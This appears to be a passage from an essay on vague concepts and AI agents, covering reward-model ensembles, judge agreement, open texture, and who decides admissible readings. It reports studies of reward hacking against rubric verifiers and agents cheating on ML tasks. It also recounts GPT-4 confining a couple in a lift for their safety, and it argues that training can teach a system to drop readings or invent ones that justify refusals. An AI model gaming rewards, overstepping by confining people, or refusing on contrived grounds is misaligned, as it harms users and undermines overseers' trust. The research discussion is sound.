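Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the more pessimistic reward models, but pays a price for departing from equal weights. A number β sets the price. If r is the score from a randomly chosen member and E is the average over members, the combined score is

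−β ln E[e^(−r/β)].

As β falls from very large values toward 0, the result moves from the average score to the lowest score, because the adversary shifts more weight onto the member that gives the lowest score. The disagreement penalty subtracts the variance of the scores, divided by 2β, from the average. This matches the formula exactly if the scores follow a normal distribution.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 5 and the other two score it −5. The average is 3 and the lowest score is −5.

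| β | Combined score by the formula | Average minus disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| **1** | −3.4 | −5.0 |
| **0.5** | −4.2 | −13.0 |

In the last row, the penalty gives the response a score far below any member's, which is more pessimistic than the evidence could justify. The penalty is also hard to estimate. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members the measured variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't report which setting works best. But it shows that a developer who takes the lowest score assumes the reward models could be wrong by any amount, while one who takes the average assumes their uncertainty doesn't matter.

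Taking an ensemble's lowest score helps most when some members are wrong and others aren't. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a language model trained against an ensemble's average soon learns to produce responses that some members overrate and others don't, which taking the lowest score should prevent. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes a similar effect in a planner that controlled a simulated walking robot, using several learned models to predict the effects of its actions. When the planner rated plans by their most favourable prediction, it chose ones that failed if the models were slightly wrong. Switching to the lowest prediction during updates and the median during evaluation improved performance substantially.

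The plan whose most favourable prediction is highest is best on at least one model, so Caprice would allow it. That is a good reason not to use Caprice when the candidates are fallible guesses about the physical world. The reason is weaker when the candidates are precisifications, because no physical outcome can prove them wrong.

### Errors that every judge shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose three judges give a response 8, 8 and 7. Its true quality might be 8, in which case only the third judge is wrong, by 1 point, or it might be 3, in which case the judges have overrated it by 5, 5 and 4. The scores and the disagreement among the judges are the same in both cases, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish them.

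Shared errors also make extra judges less useful. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. Afrin and Shihab found that four real judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. If further judges were equally correlated, even an unlimited number would be worth no more than about 1.8 independent judges.

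They also compared the lowest-score rule with others on school mathematics problems, which have definite right answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and five judges chose one. At least one of the 32 was correct for 44 of the problems. The rules found a correct answer for this many:

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| **Lowest score** | 13 |
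| **Plain average** | 12 |
| **Best single judge** | 9 |

The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Ensembles of five chose slightly better answers than single judges on average, and they overrated their choices less. This is a narrow test, with one task and a weak model writing the answers, but it provides no evidence that requiring agreement beats averaging. Each rule had to pick one of the 32 answers even when all of them were wrong, so the ensembles could not show caution by declining to choose. An ensemble that could decline would need a minimum score as well as a rule for combining scores.

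Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used unanimity to detect reward hacking, not to prevent it. They trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions. A single AI verifier checked each response against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and credited those it judged satisfied. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the same responses, and the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected.

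With a weak verifier, the rate of false credit rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 per cent on scientific ones. The true rates are probably higher, because a credit counted as false only if all three judges rejected it, and one of them may have been too lenient. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. The most common error was accepting a response that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

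The three judges did not supply the reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model trained to satisfy all three would have learned to fool them too. It does show that stricter agreement can't remove errors that come from a shared rubric, because judges can agree on every criterion and still miss what the rubric leaves out. Even with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubric didn't penalise these faults enough.

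A small check in *BAITBENCH* (2026) also gives reason for caution about relying on agreement between judges. Two AI models judged whether AI agents had cheated on machine learning tasks, and agreed on 93.6 per cent of runs. The researchers then asked people to judge some runs chosen for their difficulty. Where the two models agreed, people confirmed their verdict in 18 of 23 cases, or 78 per cent. Each model on its own matched the people in 19 of 25 cases, or 76 per cent. Requiring the models to agree therefore barely improved the match with human verdicts on these runs, though the samples are tiny and the cases weren't typical.

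Another approach is to stop relying on a handful of trained models for the candidates. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent for the worst case among all reward functions that have a given correlation with the one the designers wrote. These include functions that no trained model represents, so the candidates need not share the training data's gaps. Someone still has to choose the correlation, though, and the paper tests nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. A lower value admits stranger reward functions and makes the agent more cautious, as a lower value for lava does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, still lists the design of objectives that withstand such errors among the field's most important open problems.

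Outside evidence is easy to get for school mathematics, where developers can check an ensemble against the answer key, but much harder to get for open-ended requests. Afrin and Shihab tried two more judges, from different model families, as possible outside references. The two judges' rankings of responses correlated at 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Borderline cases of a word like "harm" have no answer key. Five models trained on the same labels may do well on every clear case that developers test and then agree about a case that the word's meaning leaves open.

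## Applying old concepts to unforeseen situations

The five documents lay on a single scale of sensitivity, so the company could see in advance where it would have doubts. Suppose someone asks the assistant to release a language model that the company trained on its customers' bank details. Nobody can read the details by opening the model's file, but a skilled user might get the model to repeat some of them. The lines p₁, p₂ and p₃ don't settle whether the assistant should release the model, because they sort documents that people read.

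Strictly speaking, a precisification settles every sentence, so each of the three must stand for at least two finer ones that agree about documents a to e but disagree about the trained model. Nobody had listed the finer ones because nobody needed to tell them apart until the model existed.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this feature of words "open texture" in 1945. A word has open texture if there could be a case in which neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. In *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), Shapiro and the linguist Craige Roberts (not the Roberts of earlier sections) add a real example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. The word "mother"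 was definite enough until technology allowed one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the foetus and a third to bring up the child.

Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remove vagueness but not open texture. We can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, because we already know that doubts about "tall" concern height. Open texture leaves room for doubts that nobody has thought of, and we can't write a rule to settle those in advance.

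In 1975, Fine distinguished words that have borderline cases from words that could have them, which he says is roughly Waismann's distinction. If every man had either a full head of hair or none, "bald" would have no borderline cases, but it could still have them. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) criticises Waismann for treating open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and the two do seem to differ in a way that matters to an agent. In Fine's imaginary world, anyone who understood "bald" could describe the missing borderline cases, so an agent could list the word's precisifications before it met a man with thinning hair, whereas few people in 1900 could have done this for "mother".

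Many philosophers would exempt words for natural kinds, such as "gold". On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of our samples, and science can discover what that is. Shapiro and Roberts take no side, but point out that how we classify things depends on our purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, for example, and biologists with oranges. Even in physics there is not always a single answer, and it is hard to imagine a discovery that would reveal the underlying nature of "harm" or "confidential".

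### Newton's "mass"

In Newton's physics, a body's mass stays the same however fast the body moves, and multiplying it by the body's velocity gives its momentum. According to relativity, no quantity does both. Rest mass, also called proper mass, stays the same. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum but grows with speed v, where c is the speed of light:

relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

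A body with a rest mass of 1 kg that moves at 0.6 of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg, since v²/c² is 0.36, the square root of 1 − 0.36 is 0.8, and 1/0.8 is 1.25. At the speed of a car, its rest mass and relativistic mass differ by about five trillionths of a gram, so Newton had no reason to distinguish them.

Hartry Field asked in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) which of the two Newton's word stood for. We can sort things that a Newtonian might say about the fast body by their truth on each reading:

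| Newtonian sentence | "Mass" as rest mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its mass is at least 1 kg. | true | true | true |
| A body with more mass and the same velocity would have more momentum. | true | true | true |
| Its momentum is its mass times its velocity. | false | true | indeterminate |
| Its mass is the same as when it was at rest. | true | false | indeterminate |
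| Its momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same as when it was at rest. | false | false | false |
| The force needed to speed it up is its mass times its acceleration. | false | false | false |

The last sentence is false on both readings. It implies a force of 1 newton if "mass" means rest mass and 1.25 newtons if it means relativistic mass, but speeding the body up by one metre per second every second takes 1.95 newtons.

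Field concludes that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted each quantity and fully denoted neither. On his account, a Newtonian sentence is true if it is true whichever of the two we assign to "mass", and false if it is false either way. This is supertruth with candidate referents in place of precisifications, and Field published it two years before Fine's paper.

This account keeps what Newtonians got right. If "mass" had denoted nothing, a Newtonian who weighed a stone accurately and reported its mass would have said nothing true. If it had denoted rest mass, the formula for momentum would have been simply false, and if it had denoted relativistic mass, the principle that mass never changes would have been false. Field sees nothing in Newton's usage that favours either rest mass or relativistic mass over the other. The account also respects penumbral connections, since the fifth sentence,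 like "the blob is pink and red", is false even though both claims it joins are indeterminate.

Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), with an older example. Before Newton, people did not distinguish weight from mass, which are almost exactly proportional for objects on the ground. So it is indeterminate whether their "heavier than" meant having more weight or more mass. A 5 kg rock on the Moon has more mass than a 2 kg rock on Earth but weighs less (about 8 newtons compared with about 20), so there is no fact about whether it is "heavier" in the old sense. A 20 kg rock on the Moon weighs about 32 newtons, so it is heavier than the Earth rock on either reading.

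### Objections to partial denotation

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend thought that a change of theory changes meanings more than this. For Kuhn, Newton's "mass" and Einstein's refer to different things, so relativity preserves none of Newton's truths about mass. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, replies that whether the referent changes depends on how close together the possible referents are. If a bag of coins weighing about 5 grams each comes to 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because the number of coins must be whole. Similarly, a word can keep its referent despite a good deal of error when the candidates are sparse, but a small change of theory is enough to shift it to a nearby candidate when they are dense.

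Norton's answer to Kuhn doesn't solve Field's problem, which is more like the case of a bag that weighs 52.5 grams. But the distinction helps anyone listing readings of a term. A short list may be complete for "mass", because few physical quantities are serious candidates, but the candidates for "harm" are probably dense, meaning that there will usually be another one between any two on the list.

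Others say that Newton meant rest mass. John Earman and Arthur Fine (not Kit Fine) argued this against Field in 1977, and physicists now mostly talk as if it were so. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that relativistic mass has been falling out of use and that its opponents call rest mass simply "mass". In lecture notes on relativity, the physicist Nicolai Lang identifies rest mass with Newton's mass because the relativistic formula for momentum reduces to Newton's at low speeds. That can't decide the matter by itself, since relativistic mass also reduces to Newton's mass at low speeds. What physicists now find convenient is also poor evidence of what Newton meant. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, discusses a similar difficulty for Philip Kitcher's theory of reference, which is that philosophers use hindsight to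 choose which of a past scientist's beliefs fixed what a word referred to. An agent facing a new case can't use hindsight to make that choice.

Partial denotation may also make it too easy for old words to refer to something. *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds* (2014) finds a mild form of this problem in Field's theory. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Christina McLeish has proposed that some abandoned terms partially referred and partially failed to refer. The 2014 paper objects that her version would make past theories containing such terms true a priori, which they plainly were not. McLeish's idea is still useful for the company because it raises the possibility that the trained model isn't a "document" in any sense, and that the company needs a new rule for it instead of a new reading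 of the old one.

David Papineau raised the most important objection here. Field thinks that many of today's scientific terms are themselves indeterminate, so "rest mass" may one day split as "mass" did, and a sentence that is true on both of today's readings may be true on only some of tomorrow's. Papineau saw no reason to suppose that any sentence would stay true on all of them. This seems too pessimistic about the report of the stone's weight, which leaves a margin for error wide enough to cover any sensible successor to "mass". But it is a fair warning about sentences that describe bodies in untested conditions, and Field himself allows that physicists may find distinctions we have missed.

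### Death after the ventilator

For most of history, doctors did not have to ask which lost function made a patient dead. If the heart, the breathing or the brain stopped for good, the other two soon stopped too. From the 1950s, mechanical ventilators could keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain had been destroyed. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating such patients as dead. Its report mentioned the burden on patients, families and hospitals, and the risk that the old criteria would cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplant.

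At least three readings of "dead" fit nearly all the cases that doctors had met before:

| Patient | Dead when heartbeat and breathing are lost for good | Dead when all brain function is lost for good | Dead when consciousness is lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A body in a mortuary** | dead | dead | dead |
| **A ventilated patient with a destroyed brain and a beating heart** | alive | dead | dead |
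| **A patient who will never regain consciousness but breathes unaided** | alive | alive | dead |
| **A patient asleep under anaesthetic** | alive | alive | alive |

The shared verdicts in the first and last rows were enough for undertakers, insurers and most doctors, but they did not settle whether a surgeon could take the heart of the patient in the second row. More tests would not have helped, because doctors already knew the patient's condition.

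Shapiro and Roberts say a community can respond to a case like this by deciding it, coining new terms, or letting the word take on more than one sense. With "death", people did all three. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law of 1980, people are dead if they meet either of the first two criteria in the table, and most American states adopted it or something similar. Doctors began to speak of "brain death". The word also came to apply differently in different places. A hospital in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead in December 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets families reject brain death on religious grounds, and she was legally alive there until 2018.

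Some defenders of the brain criterion deny that anyone had to make a decision, because "death" always meant that the organism had stopped working as a whole and doctors merely found a better test for it. Earman and Fine similarly say that by "mass" Newton always meant rest mass. But some ventilated bodies with no detectable brain function have healed wounds, fought infections and sustained pregnancies, which suggests that they were still working as a whole.

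Under a unanimity rule, surgeons would have taken organs only from patients who were dead on every reading, and so would have waited until the heart had stopped. Many transplant teams do this. They withdraw the ventilator with the family's agreement and wait a few minutes after the last heartbeat. But by then the heart has stopped "for good" only in the sense that nobody is going to restart it, even though restarting it might still be possible. Some teams now block the arteries to the brain and then restore blood flow inside the body to preserve the organs. The American College of Physicians objected in 2021, partly because this appears to reverse the loss of circulation on which the doctors based the declaration of death. So the cautious reading was itself ambiguous, since "stopped for good" could mean that the heart would not be restarted or that it could not be. Nobody had needed to distinguish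 these before doctors could restart a stopped heart.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong described the same pattern in AI systems in a 2020 post, *Model splintering*. An agent learns its concepts and goals within one model of the world. When it moves to a wider environment or a more detailed model, features that used to occur together may no longer do so, and the old concept can then be extended in several ways that all fit the agent's experience. Armstrong calls finding a good extension "concept extrapolation", and in 2022 he co-founded the company Aligned AI to work on it.

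One of the company's tests, HappyFaces, uses photographs with words printed on them. In the labelled images, happy faces carry the word "HAPPY" and sad faces carry "SAD". A second, unlabelled set includes happy faces marked "SAD" and sad faces marked "HAPPY". The learner has to find both ways of sorting the images, by expression and by text, even though both fit the labels equally well.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, describes one way to do this. A single network has several outputs, each of which gives an image its own label. Training rewards the outputs for getting the labelled images right and for making statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled ones, so each output tends to rely on a different feature. A person then labels a few of the images on which the outputs disagree, and the system keeps the output that best fits those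 labels.

The same problem arises with goals. In the video game CoinRun, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues (2023) reported that their agent could learn to go for the coin without new information about rewards. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents on levels that another program chose because the agents were doing badly on them. Such a program tends to choose levels where the real goal and its stand-in require different actions. These agents were less likely to learn the wrong goal than agents trained on randomly generated levels, though the method did not always work.

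In CoinRun, the designers knew they wanted the coin. The method of Lee and colleagues could also have found the patients on whom the readings of "dead" disagreed, but whoever labelled those patients would have had to decide whether to count them as dead, just as the manager had to rule on borderline documents.

### Readings missing from the list

Even when all the readings on an agent's list agree, the agent can't infer what a reading missing from the list would support. Similarly, the guarantees for selective classifiers failed when the true mapping was not among the candidates.

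Even "mass" had another possible reading. Around 1905, physicists including Einstein also used "longitudinal mass", defined so that force equals mass times acceleration when the force acts along the line of motion. For the fast body it is 1.95 kg, so "Its mass is less than 1.5 kg" is true on both of Field's readings but false on this one. One could argue for leaving longitudinal mass off the list, since Newton stated his law of force in terms of changes in momentum. But leaving it off requires that argument, and an agent that had never heard of longitudinal mass would have reported that all the readings agreed without knowing that the list was open to dispute.

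Testing the list on familiar cases does not reveal such gaps. For two centuries after Newton, every measurement of mass was consistent with both rest mass and relativistic mass, and more measurements at ordinary speeds would not have shown that there were two readings to list. When two readings disagree about a familiar case, people usually notice and start to distinguish them, so the readings that nobody has listed are mostly those that can disagree with the others only about unfamiliar cases. The agent is therefore least likely to have a complete list in the most novel cases, where it needs one most.

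An agent could try to complete its list of readings mechanically. Suppose it notes that the dead have always lost three functions together: heartbeat, unaided breathing and brain function. Of the eight combinations of working and lost functions, two are familiar and six are mixed. A reading of "dead" must include or exclude each of the six, which gives 2⁶, or 64, readings. If we add the penumbral connection that losing a further function never brings a dead person back to life, 18 readings remain.

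These 18 include "dead if any of the three is lost" and "dead only if all three are lost", which disagree about all six cases where some but not all of the functions are lost. An agent that acted only on agreement among the 18 would therefore have no verdict in any of those cases.

Clear cases help rule out readings. During some heart operations, the patient's heart and breathing both stop while a machine supplies the brain with blood, and everyone counts the patient as alive. That eliminates 13 of the 18 readings. On the other five, nobody with a working brain is dead. But the ventilated patient with a beating heart and a destroyed brain is dead on three of them and alive on two.

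Someone might object that the patient on the operating table counts as alive only because the surgeons will restart the heart. If so, the agent's list of features was incomplete, because it left out whether a loss is permanent. The mechanical method can combine the features it has in every possible way, but it can't supply one that nobody recorded. Whether a proposed new reading is admissible also depends on who has the authority to add it.

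### Staying close to known examples

An agent may be able to tell that a case is new even if it can't say which readings of a concept will give different verdicts on it. A Newtonian who had never heard of relativity could still have known that nobody had weighed anything moving at 0.6 times the speed of light. In *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, Rivat (2025) suggests a related test for whether a term in a physical theory refers, which is whether we can specify its supposed referent within the range of conditions where the theory is accurate. He argues that, for theories whose limits are known, this test works before a better theory comes along.

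Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have proposed building this caution into an agent's concepts. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), which he wrote with Jessica Taylor and two colleagues, calls such concepts conservative. An ordinary classifier learns a simple boundary between positive and negative examples, and the positive side may include strange things that resemble none of the examples. The boundary of a conservative concept fits tightly around the positive examples. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, an agent with a conservative concept of a burrito makes one very like those it has seen, and so avoids making a poisonous one even if nobody thought to include poisonous burritos among the negative examples. If the company's assistant had a conservative concept of "releasable", it would withhold the trained model because the model is unlike anything the company has released.

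The company has to choose carefully which concept to make conservative. A conservative concept of "confidential" would cover only files much like those the company has already classed as confidential, so the assistant would release the trained model. The assistant also needs a measure of similarity. If it compares files by size and format, it will treat an ordinary-looking spreadsheet as familiar even if someone could reconstruct the customers' details from it. And if it adds each new release to its examples, its concept of what it may release can widen step by step, as in the sorites paradox.

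Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter prove a result of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent plans for the worst case among a set of models of the world, and can hand a decision to a human mentor. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will very probably never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before, even if its designers never specified which events worried them. The idea behind the proof is that, for any such event, the set includes a model that matches all past experience but predicts that rewards will vanish once the event occurs, so the agent avoids it. In effect, the agent makes up for any readings missing from its list by treating anything unprecedented as a disaster.

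That entry is useful only if the agent has a familiar option to fall back on. The assistant can withhold the trained model, as it has withheld other files. But the doctors who first had a patient with a beating heart and a destroyed brain had no familiar option, because no earlier doctor had either switched off a ventilator or kept one running in such a case.

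## Who decides which precisifications are admissible

Somebody must have chosen the company's three lines, p₁, p₂ and p₃, and left others off the list. Under a unanimity rule, that person has a great deal of control over what the assistant does.

Fine's theory is little help in choosing such a person. He officially leaves "admissible" undefined, though he unofficially counts an assignment of truth values as admissible if it fits some way of making the words more precise. This doesn't help identify those ways. The only conditions he sets for admissibility are the familiar ones about clear cases and penumbral connections.

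With the five documents, these conditions leave only p₁, p₂ and p₃, provided everyone agrees that a is clearly releasable and that d and e are clearly confidential. But people can disagree about which cases are clear, and they can change which precisifications are admissible without ever discussing precisifications. If the sales department persuades the company that b is clearly releasable, p₁ is no longer admissible. If the lawyers instead persuade it that c is clearly confidential, p₃ is no longer admissible.

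Supervaluationists usually assume that facts about language single out one correct set of precisifications. Sud (2018), in *Plurivaluationism, supersententialism and the problem of the many languages*, lists the main candidates for these facts: linguistic conventions, speakers' intentions, causal relations between words and things, and how natural a category is. Philosophers disagree about which of them matter. Sud also finds it incredible that such facts are rich enough to give a vague word a single precise meaning. One could equally doubt that they are rich enough to pick out a single exact set of precisifications. Even if they were, an agent would need to rely on somebody's account of which precisifications the set contained.

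### Longer lists settle less

Let S(P) be the set of sentences that are true on every precisification in P. Suppose Q contains everything in P and perhaps more. Any sentence that is true throughout Q is then true throughout P, so

S(Q) ⊆ S(P).

Adding a precisification to the admissible list can stop a sentence from being supertrue but can never make one supertrue. A list with one member settles every question, while a list of every possible assignment of truth values would settle only the truths of logic.

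Two eccentric readings of "confidential" show how this affects an assistant. On p₀ all five documents are confidential, even the published brochure, while on p₄ none of them is, not even the customers' bank details. The assistant may need the support of every admissible reading to release a document, or it may need that support to withhold one.

| Precisifications on the list | Released if releasing needs unanimity | Released if withholding needs unanimity |
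|---|---|---|
| **p₁, p₂, p₃** | a | a, b, c |
| **p₁ removed** | a, b | a, b, c |
| **p₃ removed** | a | a, b |
| **p₀ added** | none | a, b, c |
| **p₄ added** | a | all five |

If the assistant may release information only when every admissible precisification supports releasing it, admitting p₀ stops it from releasing anything, and leaving out p₁ permits it to send b. If it may withhold information only when every admissible precisification supports withholding it, the dangerous mistake is admitting p₄, because the assistant then leaks everything.

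When an assistant acts only on what every admissible reading supports, it is easier to block an action than to defend it. An opponent needs only one admissible reading that counts against the action, while a supporter has to get every such reading ruled out.

### Whale oil and fish oil

The New York court that heard the whale-oil case had to choose between two readings of "fish". According to List and colleagues, the defendant disputed the inspector's fee, arguing that whale oil is not fish oil because whales are mammals. The court found for the inspector, relying on an everyday sense of "fish" that covers sea creatures in general.

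"Fish" may have been ambiguous rather than vague by Fine's test, but the question of authority is the same. The parties disagreed about whose sense of the word should determine a fee. Each could have explained the other's sense and said correctly what it covered, so neither needed a better grasp of English.

Fine's two conditions would not have helped the court, because the inspector thought whales were clearly fish and the defendant thought they clearly were not. Each could have used the condition about clear cases to rule out the other's reading as inadmissible.

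The court would have done better to consider the purpose of the inspection. If the law existed to protect buyers from bad oil, the court should have asked whether buyers of whale oil ran the same risks as buyers of cod-liver oil, which doesn't depend on how whales breathe. If the law mainly existed to raise money, the court might have favoured the person being charged, as American courts have often done when a tax law was unclear. The ruling settled only what "fish oil" meant for the purpose of the fee, so naturalists could go on calling whales mammals.

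### Usage, authors and experts

Three of the possible standards for admissibility have some claim to reflect what the words mean. One is ordinary usage, which gives people fair warning. A patient who reads "we share your records only with your consent" can't be expected to know a clinic's private definition of "consent". But ordinary usage left the borderline cases open in the first place, and somebody still has to separate usage from error. Suppose 3 employees in 100 say that the published brochure is confidential. They may be confused, or they may have noticed that it names a client who never agreed to appear in it. A rule that ignored any reading with less than 5 per cent support would exclude their reading in either case.

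The author of an instruction knows what it was for and has to answer for the results, and the assistant can often ask her. But she may never have thought about the case, or she may have an interest in the answer. A manager who finds that document b records her own mistake has a reason to rule it confidential. Many instructions also have no single author. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. They may not all have meant the same thing by "harm".

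Experts can notice readings that others have missed. A privacy specialist may know that a postcode, birth date and sex are often enough to identify someone, and so propose a stricter reading of "anonymous". But an expert on a subject may not know what a rule about it is for. A zoologist could have told the New York court everything about whales without settling who owed the inspector money. With "harm" or "needy", people may not even agree on who the experts are.

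### Courts, affected people and the system

The remaining candidates do not need to claim a better grasp of meaning. A court has authority to end a dispute. It hears both sides and gives reasons, and its decisions guide later cases. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe other safeguards that AI developers mostly lack. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, for example, American courts can refuse to enforce a law that is too unclear to guide behaviour. But courts are slow and usually rule after the assistant has already sent the document. A company could set up its own appeals panel, which would be faster but less independent.

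The people an agent affects have to live with its mistakes, and they may know of harms that its designers haven't considered. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment is a question of governance because developers, users, regulators and affected people want different things. In one of his examples, developers build predictive policing systems from biased arrest records, and the communities that suffer most have the least chance to correct those systems.

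That is a strong argument for giving such communities a say, but a weaker one for giving each member a veto. Affected people disagree with one another, so a rule requiring thousands of them to agree would rarely permit anything. Deciding who gets a say is also circular, because who may help define "harm" depends on whom the agent could harm, and that partly depends on what "harm" covers.

The system itself is always available when a case comes up, can answer at once, and has read far more examples of how people use the word than any manager has. But it would have a conflict of interest. Developers usually reward a system in training for completing tasks, and under a cautious rule, each reading it drops lets it complete more of them. If it earns more reward when it happens to overlook p₁, training will strengthen that habit, even if the system has no plan to deceive. A developer who rewarded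 it for avoiding complaints could create the opposite habit of inventing far-fetched readings to justify a refusal.

A dialogue between He and colleagues and GPT-4 shows that a system can settle on one reading without being asked to. They gave the model control of an imaginary lift and told it to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, one of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let a human come to harm. A couple who had not heard about a lockdown for a deadly virus wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and locked the couple in for their own safety. When told that some time had passed, it let them out on the grounds that keeping them in might do more harm than good. Letting the couple walk into an epidemic breaks the law on one reading of "harm", and imprisoning them breaks it on another. An agent that admitted both readings would have found no action that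 was harmless on both, which would have been a good reason to warn the couple instead of confining them.

The company could split the job among the candidates. The assistant, the staff and the customers could all add readings, but only a named manager could remove them, and she would have to record why. If the assistant releases a document only when every reading supports it, a reading added by mistake causes unnecessary refusals, which people will complain about, while one removed by mistake may cause a leak that nobody notices. The manager would have to deal with frivolous additions quickly, or one prankster could stop the assistant from releasing anything. If the assistant instead needs unanimity to withhold documents, additions are the greater danger and need the stricter check.

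### A list for each community

Nobody has to merge every community's readings into a single list. In 2021 Gómez Álvarez and Rudolph introduced standpoint logic, which gives each point of view a list of its own. As *Non-Monotonic S4F Standpoint Logic (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2025) sets it out, a model has three parts:

- Π is a non-empty set of precisifications.
- σ assigns each standpoint s a set of precisifications σ(s) drawn from Π. The universal standpoint, u, has all of them.
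- γ specifies which simple sentences are true on each precisification.

"□ₛ A" is true when A is true on every precisification in σ(s), and "◇ₛ A" is true when A is true on at least one. *Automating Reasoning with Standpoint Logic via Nested Sequents* (2022) reads them as "according to s, it is unequivocal that A" and "according to s, it is conceivable that A". When s is the universal standpoint, □ᵤ is the operator D, "definitely".

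Suppose everyday speakers in New York (e) call whales fish but haven't made up their minds about seals, while naturalists (n) exclude both:

| Precisification | Standpoint | Cod-liver oil is fish oil | Whale oil is fish oil | Seal oil is fish oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **π₁** | everyday speakers | true | true | true |
| **π₂** | everyday speakers | true | true | false |
| **π₃** | naturalists | true | false | false |

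On a single list of admissible precisifications, "whale oil is fish oil" and "seal oil is fish oil" would both be indeterminate, which would hide the difference between them. With a separate list for each community, □ₑ(whale oil is fish oil) and □ₙ(whale oil is not fish oil) are both true, so the two communities disagree about whale oil although neither is in doubt. Everyday speakers are themselves undecided about seal oil. An agent could deal with doubt by asking for a ruling, but when communities disagree it has to know which one to follow.

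The logic can also state that one standpoint is a sharper version of another. *Towards Propositional KLM-Style Defeasible Standpoint Logics* (2024) calls such claims "standpoint sharpening statements". If oil inspectors have a sharper version of the everyday standpoint, their precisifications are all among π₁ and π₂, so they can rule on seal oil but must count whale oil as fish oil. A company could similarly let its lawyers sharpen "confidential" without letting them overturn anything the rest of the company finds unequivocal.

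Standpoint logic doesn't determine which standpoint the court should adopt, and it doesn't avoid the effect of longer lists. If an agent may act only when □ₑ A and □ₙ A are both true, A must be true on every precisification in σ(e) and every one in σ(n). Giving a second community a veto is therefore the same as adding its precisifications to the first community's list.

Designers also have to be careful when they take the meanings of different words from different communities. Suppose the lawyers' standpoint makes document c confidential and the press office's makes it public. Each standpoint is coherent, but an assistant that took "confidential" from the lawyers and "public" from the press office would conclude that c is both. When two words have a penumbral connection, both meanings should come from the same standpoint.

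### Measuring how far interpreters disagree

A designer can give the same rule to several interpreters and see where they disagree. Luxi He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. They showed five open language models 1,000 conversations between people and chatbots and asked whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including one that required responses to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85 per cent of conversations. An agent that needed all five models to agree would seldom get a verdict on those two rules.

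He and colleagues measure disagreement by its entropy. If a share q of the interpreters say that a response complies and the rest say that it does not, the entropy is

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. With twelve interpreters, one dissenter gives an entropy of about 0.41.

Telling every model how to interpret rules can reduce disagreement. The researchers wrote twelve strategies based on principles American judges use, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They tested these on the five rules that had divided the models most. For each rule, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no strategy. Without one, they mostly read rules broadly, though not every rule.

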